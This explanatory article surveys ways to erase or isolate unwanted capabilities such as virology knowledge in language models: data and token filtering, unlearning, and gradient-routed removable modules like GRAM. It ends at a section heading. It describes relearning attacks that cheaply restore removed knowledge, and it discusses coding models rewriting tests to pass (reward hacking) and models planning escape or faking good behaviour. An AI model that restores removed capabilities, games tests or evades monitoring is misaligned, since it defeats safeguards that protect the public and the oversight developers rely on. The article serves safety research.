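# Erasing an unwanted AI capability or keeping it in a removable module

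## What it means to erase or isolate a capability

A large language model trained on scientific papers will usually learn some virology. Virology is a standard example of dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that to make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. A developer with virology papers in its training data can keep what they teach in the finished model, keep it in a separate file attached only for some users, or keep it in neither, in which case vaccine laboratories can't use it either.

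Erasing a capability leaves no copy of it anywhere, while isolating it means confining it during training to a part of the network that can be removed later. The same choice applies to unwanted behaviour, such as a coding model's habit of cheating on its tests.

### What training changes

A model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). For a single token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next: about 2.3 if p was 0.1, about 0.7 if p was 0.5. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, for how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Each training step moves the parameters a little way downhill:

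θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. The rule doesn't confine learning to one part of the network. Training on a sentence about how a virus enters a cell shifts parameters all over the network by small amounts, and so does training on sentences about cooking or contract law. This is why nobody can simply delete what a finished model has learned about virology.

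Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a layer of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. The MLP matters here because it is easy to widen. If a developer puts a new group of neurons beside the existing ones, the two outputs just add up. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, write the layer as

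h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the ordinary MLP, the other Eᵢ are the added groups, and each mᵢ is 1 or 0. One such group, taken across all the layers, is a module. Setting its m to 0 is ablation: the module's numbers may still exist, but they no longer affect the output.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller and narrower set of data. Developers use it to teach a model how to behave, but attackers can fine-tune a model on a little relevant text to bring back a capability that somebody removed. This is called a relearning attack, and Roland and colleagues imitate one with 512 passages per subject, roughly half a million tokens. Fine-tuning can also leave the original weights frozen and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and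 A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 16 holds about 131,000. An adapter is therefore a small file that a developer can attach or detach, so it can also serve as a module.

### What exactly should go

Researchers who study removal divide the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should be kept. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for procedures whose result is indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from a model trained from scratch on the same data without the forget set.

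Removing the influence of particular training data seems the right goal for personal records or a pirated novel. A developer worried about virology cares much less about whether one paper's influence survives than about whether the model can help somebody grow a pathogen. That goal is loosely defined. Yoon and colleagues use the example of bomb-making, asking whether the model should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the chemistry behind them as well. Somebody has to decide, then choose a forget set, which is data that represents the unwanted capability more or less well. Some virology will survive in general biology textbooks that nobody labelled, but a forget set wide enough to include them would remove ordinary biology too. This overlap between wanted and unwanted capabilities is called entanglement, and Roland and colleagues concede that where it is heavy, no method may be able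 to separate them cleanly.

It is also hard to measure how much of a capability remains. Raw losses are difficult to compare because each further reduction takes more computing than the last. Roland and colleagues therefore convert loss into training time. They train a baseline model on all the data, track its loss on virology text throughout training, and find the point at which it matched the model under test. The compute ratio is the share of the baseline's training completed by that point. A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the fully trained baseline, and 0.5 means it is as good as the baseline was halfway through training. The ideal for a removed capability is 0, but a model that never saw a virology paper will still score well above that, because knowing English and general science helps it predict virology text. The ratio also measures only prediction, and Anthropic's *An off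 switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the same experiments, acknowledges that they did not test performance on real tasks.

Virology is a capability, something a model is able to do. Developers also want to remove things a model tends to do when nobody asks, which Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) call propensities in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. The recurring example in this literature is reward hacking. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score from an automatic grader, so a coding model may learn to replace the test with one that always passes. Any competent coding model can write such a test, and the developer wants the model to keep that ability but not use it to cheat the grader. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same distinction to explain failures in which a model is able to do a task but a behavioural tendency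 distorts its decision.

So success with virology depends on whether a determined person can get the knowledge out, while success with reward hacking depends on how often the model cheats when it has the opportunity and no one has told it to. A method's good results on one may be weak evidence that it works on the other.

### Four treatments

**Suppression** leaves the knowledge in the weights and controls the model's output. Refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers are separate, smaller models that read the requests and the answers. When a biology classifier flags an exchange with Anthropic's Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. At launch, the classifiers blocked almost every biology question. A revision in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, although virology and toxicology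 requests still trigger the classifiers.

That episode shows one advantage of suppression, since the company could rewrite the classifier's rules and retrain the classifier without changing the large model. Suppression also lets a developer give users different levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), those two products are the same underlying model; everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, and organisations working in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. But both products still contain the knowledge of virology, and a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, may reach it. The classifiers are also separate software, so anyone running a copy of the weights can leave them out. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a post from a research group that works on openly released models, calls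 this kind of protection plausible only where people reach the model through interfaces that the developer monitors.

**Post-hoc unlearning** changes the weights of a model that has already learned the material. The obvious way is to run training backwards. Gradient ascent takes the forget set and moves the parameters uphill, so that the model becomes worse at predicting that text. On its own this tends to wreck the model, because there is no limit to how bad a prediction can get. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe the usual repair, which adds a second term for the retain set:

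L = L_forget + λ L_retain

The number λ sets how strongly the second term discourages changes to the rest of the model. Another well-known method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), pushes the model's internal activity on virology text towards a random direction and tries to preserve its activity on other text.

Ren and colleagues sort such methods by whether their designers intend removal or only suppression, and they classify RMU as suppression. Yoon and colleagues would not call it "unlearning" at all. Safety researchers mostly ignore this advice and use the word for any change to a trained model that is meant to make it lose particular knowledge or behaviour. The label alone is therefore no evidence that the knowledge or behaviour has been removed.

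**Data filtering** leaves the virology papers out before training begins. Researchers often treat it as the gold standard because it produces the model that Yoon and colleagues' definition uses for comparison, one trained on everything except the forget set. But someone has to find the papers, and each training run yields a model with one fixed set of capabilities, so a developer that wants versions with and without virology has to train twice. Filtering also cannot stop a later owner of the weights from training the model on the missing material. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found filtering effective and selective in protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. A newer hybrid method, which *DETER* (2026) tests with medical knowledge, leaves text out and also suppresses learning of the subject during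 pretraining.

**Isolation in a module** lets the network learn the virology but controls which parameters learn it. The main technique is gradient routing, which uses the label on each training example to choose the parameters that may learn from it. The general weights and the virology module both help to predict a batch of virology text, but the update goes to the module, while the general weights stay frozen all or part of the time. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, an essay in favour of the technique, describes three steps called "expand, route, ablate". The developer adds new components to the model, sends the unwanted learning there, and then deletes them. GRAM, the method of Roland and colleagues, gives each subject its own module in this way. A developer can get a similar result with LoRA by training a base model on filtered data, freezing it, and training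 an adapter on the virology papers.

The two routes to a module differ in how an unlabelled virology paper affects training. With filtering, and with LoRA on a filtered base, the paper passes as ordinary text and trains the general weights. With gradient routing, researchers hope that a module already specialised in virology will also take up most of the learning from similar unlabelled papers, a proposed effect called absorption. Roland and colleagues offer absorption as an explanation for their results with partly labelled data, but say they do not yet know whether it holds up under direct investigation.

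### Where the removable part ends up

Writers can mean quite different things by a "removable module", and the difference affects who could restore a model's virology knowledge after it is removed.

The most convenient arrangement is to keep the module in the served model, switched off by default. The developer sets its m to 1 for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and to 0 for everybody else. With four modules, a single model has sixteen possible configurations. A module is also very easy to switch back on. When Roland and colleagues raised a module's weight from zero to one, the capability returned to the baseline level and general performance did not change. Virology knowledge is much harder to extract with a clever prompt when its module is ablated than when the model only refuses, because the weights that hold the knowledge take no part in the computation, although they are still on the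 machine.

A developer can instead store the module apart from the model it serves. The public version then lacks those weights, and a separate deployment for approved users has them. Restoring the capability requires reattaching the module to the model it came from or to a similar one. This would suit a company that publishes its model's weights, since it could remove the module before release and keep the file.

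Or the developer can use the module during training and then delete it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this with reward hacking in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their method, GRAFT, trains one adapter for wanted behaviour and another for cheating, then removes the second before the model is deployed. Developers save copies of a model during training, and if any of those copies still contains the module, it is effectively stored rather than erased.

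The table compares these arrangements with suppression, assuming that the module holds the whole capability and that none of it has leaked into the general weights.

| Arrangement | Ordinary user of the service | Approved user | Someone who copies the served weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, no module | Yes, with a working jailbreak | Yes, if the developer relaxes the safeguards | Yes |
| Module in the served model, switched off | No, unless someone flips the switch | Yes, when the developer switches it on | Yes, by switching it on |
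| Module stored apart | No | Yes, on a deployment with the module attached | Only with the module file too, or by relearning |
| Module deleted after training | No | No | Only by relearning |

A data-filtered model belongs in the bottom row.

These options lead to three positions. The first is to leave no copy of the capability in the model or alongside it. The second, which *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* presents as flexible access control, is to keep the capability in a module and enable it only in deployments that need it. The third, from Ward and colleagues, is to collect unwanted learning in a module during training and discard that module before release.

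## The case for leaving nothing behind

A developer that keeps a virology module has to guard it for as long as the file exists. Someone may steal it, an employee may leak it, or an engineer may switch it on for the wrong customer by setting one number to 1. If the developer never trains the module, a thief who copies everything on its servers gets a model without knowledge of virology, and a jailbreak can't supply what is missing. EleutherAI gives the example that a model without knowledge of how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help in making one, even if it never refuses a request.

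The case for erasing a capability entirely is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can fine-tune away the refusals, so any capability the developer wants to withhold has to be missing from the weights at release. A developer that removed a module before publication would still have the file, and anyone who obtained it could add the capability back to their own copy of the model.

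Removing a capability also makes it easier to argue that a model is safe. A developer usually has to show that its model won't misuse its knowledge, or that the safeguards around it will hold. If a model still performs poorly at virology after many different attempts to tamper with it, the developer can argue that the model is unable to help. EleutherAI, following earlier safety research, treats such resistance as strong evidence that the model lacks the mechanisms needed for the task, and thinks this also applies to closed models.

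### Roger's argument for removal

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, argued for removing unwanted information from a model's weights in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024). His strict test for removal is to fine-tune the model on some of the facts it should no longer know, then test it on the others. The facts are unrelated, so learning some doesn't help with the others. If the model's score on the others goes up, the information was still in the weights. The post-hoc methods that Roger and Aghyad Deeb evaluated failed this test on facts the models had learned in pretraining.

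One reason to remove a capability is that people could misuse it, but Roger spends more time on models that work against their own developers. Such a model would struggle to threaten anyone with a pathogen if it knew no biology. It would also struggle to plan an escape if it didn't know who ran the company or what countermeasures people had devised.

Roger thinks a model could hardly work out virology, or the facts of its own situation, by thought alone, but could probably rediscover common software vulnerabilities, persuasion tactics, or the reasons a misaligned model might have for faking good behaviour. He would remove this knowledge too, provided the developer monitors the chain of thought, the reasoning that current models write out before answering. A model that has to rediscover something will probably do so in writing, where a monitor can see it.

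Roger names two problems that removal can't solve. The first is that people can put allowed knowledge to a forbidden use. A model that helps students with hacking competitions has the knowledge a criminal needs, and the difference is in the user's intentions. The second is that the model can rediscover forbidden knowledge or get it from its prompt. Roger expects this second problem to grow as models improve, and he doesn't think removal would stop a radically superintelligent system. He thinks removal is valuable in the period when models first become both very useful and very dangerous.

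Roger argues that models should lack sensitive knowledge by default, but he does not call for destroying every copy of it. He pictures a developer with several variants of a model, some of which contain the knowledge because they need it for work such as defending against cyberattacks.

He was also doubtful about filtering. A large model might infer the missing facts from the remaining data, and a developer would have to get the filter right on the first attempt, because experiments on small models don't fully predict how a large one will behave. As one alternative, he suggested teaching the model false facts about the subject so that it couldn't distinguish them from true ones. EleutherAI later tried this by training models on biology papers that another model had rewritten with errors. It worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the models'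 scores on the real subject.

### Filtering whole documents

EleutherAI had more than 400 million documents to sort, so it began with a test that required little computation. A language model listed about 6,000 terms from biology papers relevant to bioweapons. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of those terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then separated the worrying papers from ordinary biology in the remainder. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. In a stricter version, EleutherAI skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase.

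EleutherAI tested the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on background knowledge that could help somebody build a biological weapon. The exam is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so EleutherAI removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge hardly changed.

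EleutherAI then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology papers, over about 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models improved but remained below the model trained on unfiltered data. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles taught them no biothreat knowledge, but it did undo circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous text. EleutherAI calls its result "tamper resistance" rather than "robustness" because it hopes to stop attackers who have little good data, and doesn't expect a filter to withstand unlimited amounts of it.

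Anthropic's own test had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model from scratch on the rest. It scored 30.8% on a test of harmful knowledge, against 33.7% for a model trained on everything. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the margin above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. Because the unfiltered model had little harmful knowledge to remove, the experiment is weak evidence about a model that knows a great deal.

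*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the pretraining and reinforcement learning of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, but deliberately kept its general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions, and it still beat its predecessor. Finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on understanding how the program works, so hacking ability is probably entangled with general coding skill in a way that no choice of training documents can fix.

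### Filtering single words

An article about a hydroponic farm may mention *E. coli* in one clause. A document filter has to keep the whole article or lose it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, label each token instead. In the milder version of their method the loss on a document becomes

L = −Σ kₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, and kₜ is 0 if the classifier labels that token as forbidden and 1 otherwise. The model still reads the forbidden words as context, but training never adjusts it to predict them. The stronger version also replaces those words with a blank placeholder, so the model doesn't read them either.

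Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too weak to show any real danger. Labelling was the hard part, since a word like "virus" can be medical in one sentence and about computer security in the next. They first marked medical passages in a sample of text using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features people can describe. They then used this sample to train a small classifier that takes account of the words on both sides of each token.

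At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with the stronger version of token filtering predicted medical text as badly as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Rathi and Radford made these comparisons using a series of baseline models of different sizes. The gap somewhat overstates token filtering's advantage, because the test measures how well models predict the words that were hidden in training. Both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. When asked open questions, the token-filtered models produced sentences such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

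Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which partly answers Roger's worry about small experiments, since within this range of sizes they understated the effect. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend may reverse, because a large enough model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a class of models with about 3 trillion parameters, more than a thousand times the size of their largest model.

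### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The hybrid method in *DETER* first removes the most strongly medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical of the removed documents. The ordinary steps repair most of the damage the ascent causes to other subjects.

To measure the result, the researchers fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a medical archive, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. These are the results at about 1 billion parameters:

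| Method | PubMed tokens needed to catch up | Extra loss on biology questions before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with ascent steps | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

With the ascent steps, recovering the capability took over 20 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone, and the model's biology knowledge suffered less damage than under token filtering. The advantage also grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters. But 0.10 million tokens is roughly the length of one novel, and 20 times that is still a tiny amount of training on medical papers, equal to 0.010% of the model's original training data.

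These figures are hard to reconcile with the 305 million tokens of fine-tuning that EleutherAI's models withstood. The discrepancy is probably partly due to different measures. A model can quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which alone improves its predictions, whereas exam questions require particular facts. EleutherAI's baseline had also trained on far more text, so its filtered models had more to catch up on. A claim about how many tokens filtering can resist therefore means little unless it specifies the test used.

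Money may be a better measure of how hard these attacks are. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of EleutherAI's long attacks would cost about $50 in rented computing, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. That may be a little low, since EleutherAI's filtered models had still not caught up when the attack ended, but anyone who can afford a laptop could afford it.

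Experiments by Maiwald and colleagues also support this argument. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as text models learn from words, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers trained such models, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, on data that excluded viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only 36% of the improvement that unfiltered models made in predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% of the improvement for other proteins. Although the filtering was highly selective, fine-tuning on the missing sequences fully restored the lost capability, and this cost less than $80 even for the largest model.

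Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, and it closed 63% of its original gap on viral ones without any forbidden data. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead, but the result supports Roger's view that allowed knowledge can partly restore what a developer has left out.

It is also unclear whether larger filtered models resist such attacks better. Larger protein models needed a larger share of their original training to recover, but Rathi and Radford's larger text models needed a smaller share.

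A developer who leaves nothing behind has no file to guard, but the protection then depends on how hard the missing data is to find, and most of the relevant protein sequences are public. Filtering should work better where the knowledge is scarce or secret, or where the attacker doesn't know how to fine-tune a model.

### Errors in the filter

No classifier finds all the harmful text. Rathi and Radford's best one disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when they flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Their remedy is to filter aggressively, discarding much harmless text to make sure they catch the harmful text. A big enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left, though aggressive filters lowered performance somewhat on everything. Supporters of gradient routing think a module would work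 better than filtering when labels are missing.

A more accurate classifier isn't always a better filter. Chen and colleagues added the classifier that did best on their test documents as a second check, and the trained model's harmful knowledge went up slightly. They suspect the test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real training data. Mistakes do more harm with ascent steps, because the model may be trained against a harmless paper that the classifier wrongly flagged.

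Filtering has removed less neighbouring knowledge than one might expect. Chen and colleagues found that performance in chemistry and biology fell first when they filtered too hard, and Rathi and Radford's models lost a little biology knowledge under token filtering. EleutherAI's word list, though, removed nearly a tenth of the documents with little effect on most tests, and EleutherAI concluded from this that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. These tests cover school and university subjects, but a vaccine researcher needs the same virology that the filter is meant to remove, so a better classifier won't preserve it.

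Some researchers had also expected a model that lacks dangerous knowledge to be harder to control, because it wouldn't recognise a dangerous question well enough to refuse it. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to decline medical questions and answer others. After the stronger kind of token filtering, the model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered the rest. It seems to have learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough for a refusal. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

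Filtering is less promising for behaviour than for knowledge. Earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. EleutherAI guesses that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a propensity such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge and can emerge without such documents. Reward hacking looks even harder to filter out, because a coding model can learn it during reinforcement learning, where there is no document to remove. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe reward hacking and deception, hoping to make models less inclined to try them, but they didn't test the idea.

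### One set of capabilities per training run

Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could still serve a vaccine laboratory by giving the public the filtered version and teaching the missing material to a second version for trusted users. They expect this to be fairly cheap because the developer wouldn't have to start from scratch. But the second version would be a complete model with virology knowledge, so the developer would again have to guard a model file.

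EleutherAI proposes keeping virology knowledge in a database of papers instead of in the model's weights. The developer would let the filtered model search the database when it is working for an approved laboratory, and block access for everyone else. If the papers are already public, a thief gains little by stealing them. However, the laboratory gets a model that can look up virology papers but was not trained on virology, which may not be good enough for difficult work.

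### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

The database would work because filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. EleutherAI showed this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, but fine-tuning undid this. No defence that EleutherAI tried, alone or combined with filtering, held up when the model was both fine-tuned and given the abstracts.

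In 2025 EleutherAI could reply that anyone who had found the papers could read them without a model's help. That was a fair point about chatbots answering one question at a time, but it is much weaker now that models work as agents for hours or days. An agent can apply what it reads, including for a user who has the papers but lacks the training to follow them. Keeping a model ignorant protects people less as its reasoning improves, so a company that publishes a highly capable model shouldn't treat filtering as a sufficient safeguard.

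Closed models have a further defence because the developer can see the prompts. A model with virology knowledge may reveal something dangerous in response to a short, well-disguised question. With a model that lacks this knowledge, the user has to paste in the papers or have the model search for them, and the model then has to reason at length about what they mean. Rathi and Radford point out that this gives a classifier much more text to examine and makes a jailbreak harder to hide. This defence doesn't work for open weights or for a stolen copy running on the thief's own machines.

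## The case for keeping a module for trusted use

If a developer filters virology out of the training data, it can't turn that capability on for a vaccine laboratory, even one whose staff it knows and trusts. Supporters of modules want to train one model and turn its virology module on for the laboratory and off for the public.

### Why one model should have several versions

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts with the question of which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An immunologist might ask it, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system. The wording doesn't show whether the purpose is harmful, so a classifier that reads only the text must either refuse the immunologist or help the attacker. An attacker can also break an openly harmful question into several ordinary ones like this and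 combine the answers.

Wybitul therefore wants developers to refuse such questions by default and answer them for users who have proved who they are. Moderately risky knowledge might require an identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, and the riskiest might require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that asked for verification on every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The drawbacks are that the developer can link each question to a real person, and that researchers in some countries can't get the certificates.

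A developer could enforce this by training separate models, but Wybitul thinks it might need dozens. The alternative is to give one model a separate module for each category of knowledge. When the virology module switched on, the system would check the user's credentials. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the virology knowledge. Nobody had built such a system in 2025, and Wybitul called it "entirely theoretical".

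Roland and colleagues draw on the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives each user only the permissions a task requires. Developers that vet their customers usually grant access to a whole model, so a laboratory approved for virology may also get any help the model can give with breaking into computers. A customer who isn't approved gets a model that is weaker in every area.

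In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (September 2025), Cleo Nardo calculates that a developer using filtering would have to train 2ᴺ models to grant or withhold N subjects independently. That means 16 training runs for four subjects and 65,536 for the sixteen on Nardo's list. Nobody would want all of those combinations, but even five full runs would be prohibitively expensive for a frontier model. The list extends well beyond weapons and includes how the developer tests and oversees the model, which Roger wanted to keep from a model that might work against its developer. With a module, the developer could withhold this knowledge from most deployments and still supply it to a model that helps design the tests.

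### From separate experts to routed gradients

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) built an early language model with removable parts. They replaced the MLP in each layer with eight MLPs, called experts, one for each kind of text in the training data, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. Each document's label determined which expert processed it. After training, they could switch off the expert for an unwanted kind of text. They were concerned about hate speech and extremism.

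Gururangan and colleagues measured the effect of switching off an expert in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. With all the experts on, the average was 18.2. Switching off the expert for the kind of text being tested raised it to 28.5, and a model that had never trained on that kind of text scored 30.6. Removing an expert therefore took away about five sixths of the benefit of training on its text. Some of the remaining benefit presumably came from the attention layers, which learned from every document, and they warned that switching off an expert does not guarantee complete forgetting.

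The design also works less well when one subject has much less text than the others. Each expert has to learn basic English from its own subject's text, and virology papers alone won't provide enough. When Roland and colleagues tried DEMix on children's stories with small removable topics, it predicted ordinary stories only as well as their baseline did a quarter of the way through training.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the whole network read every document and restricted only which parts could learn from it. In its simplest form, their method changes the training rule to

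θⱼ ← θⱼ − η aⱼ(x) ∂L/∂θⱼ

where θⱼ is one parameter, x is the training example, and aⱼ(x) is a multiplier that the developer chooses according to the label on x. If it is 1, the parameter learns normally; if it is 0, the parameter stays frozen for that example. The developer can also choose a value below 0, which pushes the parameter away from what the example teaches. In practice the researchers mostly applied the multipliers to the signals that pass back through a layer during training, not to individual parameters.

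Researchers tested "expand, route, ablate" on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, a forest or a woodland, about a fifth of the data. They added new neurons to some layers, then trained the model from scratch while reducing or reversing the original neurons' learning on selected words in the forest stories. After training, they deleted the new neurons and fine-tuned the model very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

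When the researchers had labelled only half of the forest stories, routing removed more of the models' ability on those stories than filtering did. Nardo estimates that loss on forest stories rose by about 0.5 with routing and about 0.3 with filtering. When every story was labelled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Routing also made the models worse at the stories they were supposed to keep, and this effect grew as the researchers routed more data.

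A larger test showed that this early version wouldn't have worked as a switch. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to a small group of neurons in the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Virology was harmed more than ordinary text only after the model was repaired with 32 steps of training on ordinary text. The researchers then retrained the model on two virology documents, and its loss was still 0.18 higher than before on virology but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. A developer that deletes the neurons once may find the repair step acceptable, but a service can't repeat it every time a different customer logs in.

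The method also wasted a lot of training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which introduced an improved version called SGTM, found that a model trained with the original method ended up performing about as well as a loosely filtered model did after 20% of its training.

### How GRAM trains a model

Roland and colleagues published GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) in July 2026. In its layer formula, h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in), m₁ is always 1, so the ordinary MLP E₁ is always on. This MLP is much larger than the modules for the dual-use subjects. The general weights consist of this MLP, the attention layers and everything else outside the modules. Because these weights are always on, a virology module can rely on them for English and basic biology, which a DEMix expert could not.

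Each training batch contains one type of text. A virology batch always updates the virology module but updates the general weights only some of the time, and the modules for other subjects are off. A batch of ordinary text always updates the general weights. Sometimes one randomly chosen module is also on, and the batch updates it too.

Three settings control the process:

| Setting | What it controls | Value in the main dual-use test |
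|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary spread | How often the general weights learn from a dual-use batch | 0.5 |
| Core robustness | How often a random module joins in on ordinary text | 0.2 |
| Auxiliary factor | How many times more often than normal the model sees dual-use text | 3, or 4 for code |

Auxiliary spread sets how strictly the module isolates its subject. When Roland and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 in a small model, the compute ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 for subjects with their modules on, and from 0.69 to 0.89 for subjects with their modules off. Letting the general weights learn from virology improves the laboratory's model but leaves more virology in the public one. In the main dual-use test, the general weights learned from about half of the virology batches.

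The core robustness setting addresses the damage that Cloud and colleagues had to repair. When it is 0, the modules get no ordinary text in training, and switching one on lowered the small model's ratio on ordinary text from 0.98 to 0.87. When it is 1, the general weights come to depend on an active module, and the ratio fell to 0.79 with every module off. At values in between, the ratio was about 0.93 whether a module was on or all were off.

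To calculate a compute ratio, the researchers fit a smooth curve to the baseline's loss during training:

L(s) = A (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are numbers that make the curve fit. They read each model's equivalent number of baseline steps off this curve. If s₀ is zero, the ratio reduces to

compute ratio = (baseline's loss ÷ model's loss)^(1/α)

If α is 0.1 and the baseline finishes with a loss of 2.50 on virology text, a model with a loss of 2.70 has a ratio of (2.50 ÷ 2.70)¹⁰, or about 0.46. The model's loss is only 8% higher, but the baseline reached a loss of 2.70 less than halfway through training.

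### Children's stories

Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on two million children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. They gave four topics their own modules in a 26-million-parameter model and treated the other 44 as ordinary text. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one without any of the four topics and four that each included one of them.

They also tested MaxEnt, a post-hoc unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about what comes next in forbidden text. Another comparison model was a base trained only on the ordinary stories, with a LoRA adapter for each topic. To attack the models, they fine-tuned each one for 75 steps on 128 stories from every removed topic. These are the compute ratios:

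| Method | Ordinary stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered base with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM's results are close to those of filtering in every column, with a fifth as much training. The attack undid almost all of MaxEnt's removal, so most of the knowledge must still have been in its weights. The filtered models scored much the same as the 0.77 ratio for a removed topic without ever having seen that topic, so the ratio doesn't show that removal failed. Children's stories are so alike that a model can predict one about aliens fairly well after learning from the others.

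The difference is easier to see in the models' writing. One test story begins with a boy who wakes before dawn to a whirring noise outside. GRAM continued it with a small glowing alien in his yard when the module for alien encounters was on, and with the boy seeing tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

The researchers also raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20, dividing the same amount of text among them. Kept topics stayed at about 0.9 and removed ones between 0.65 and 0.74, so the modules still worked when there were many of them.

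### Virology, hacking, nuclear physics and Lisp

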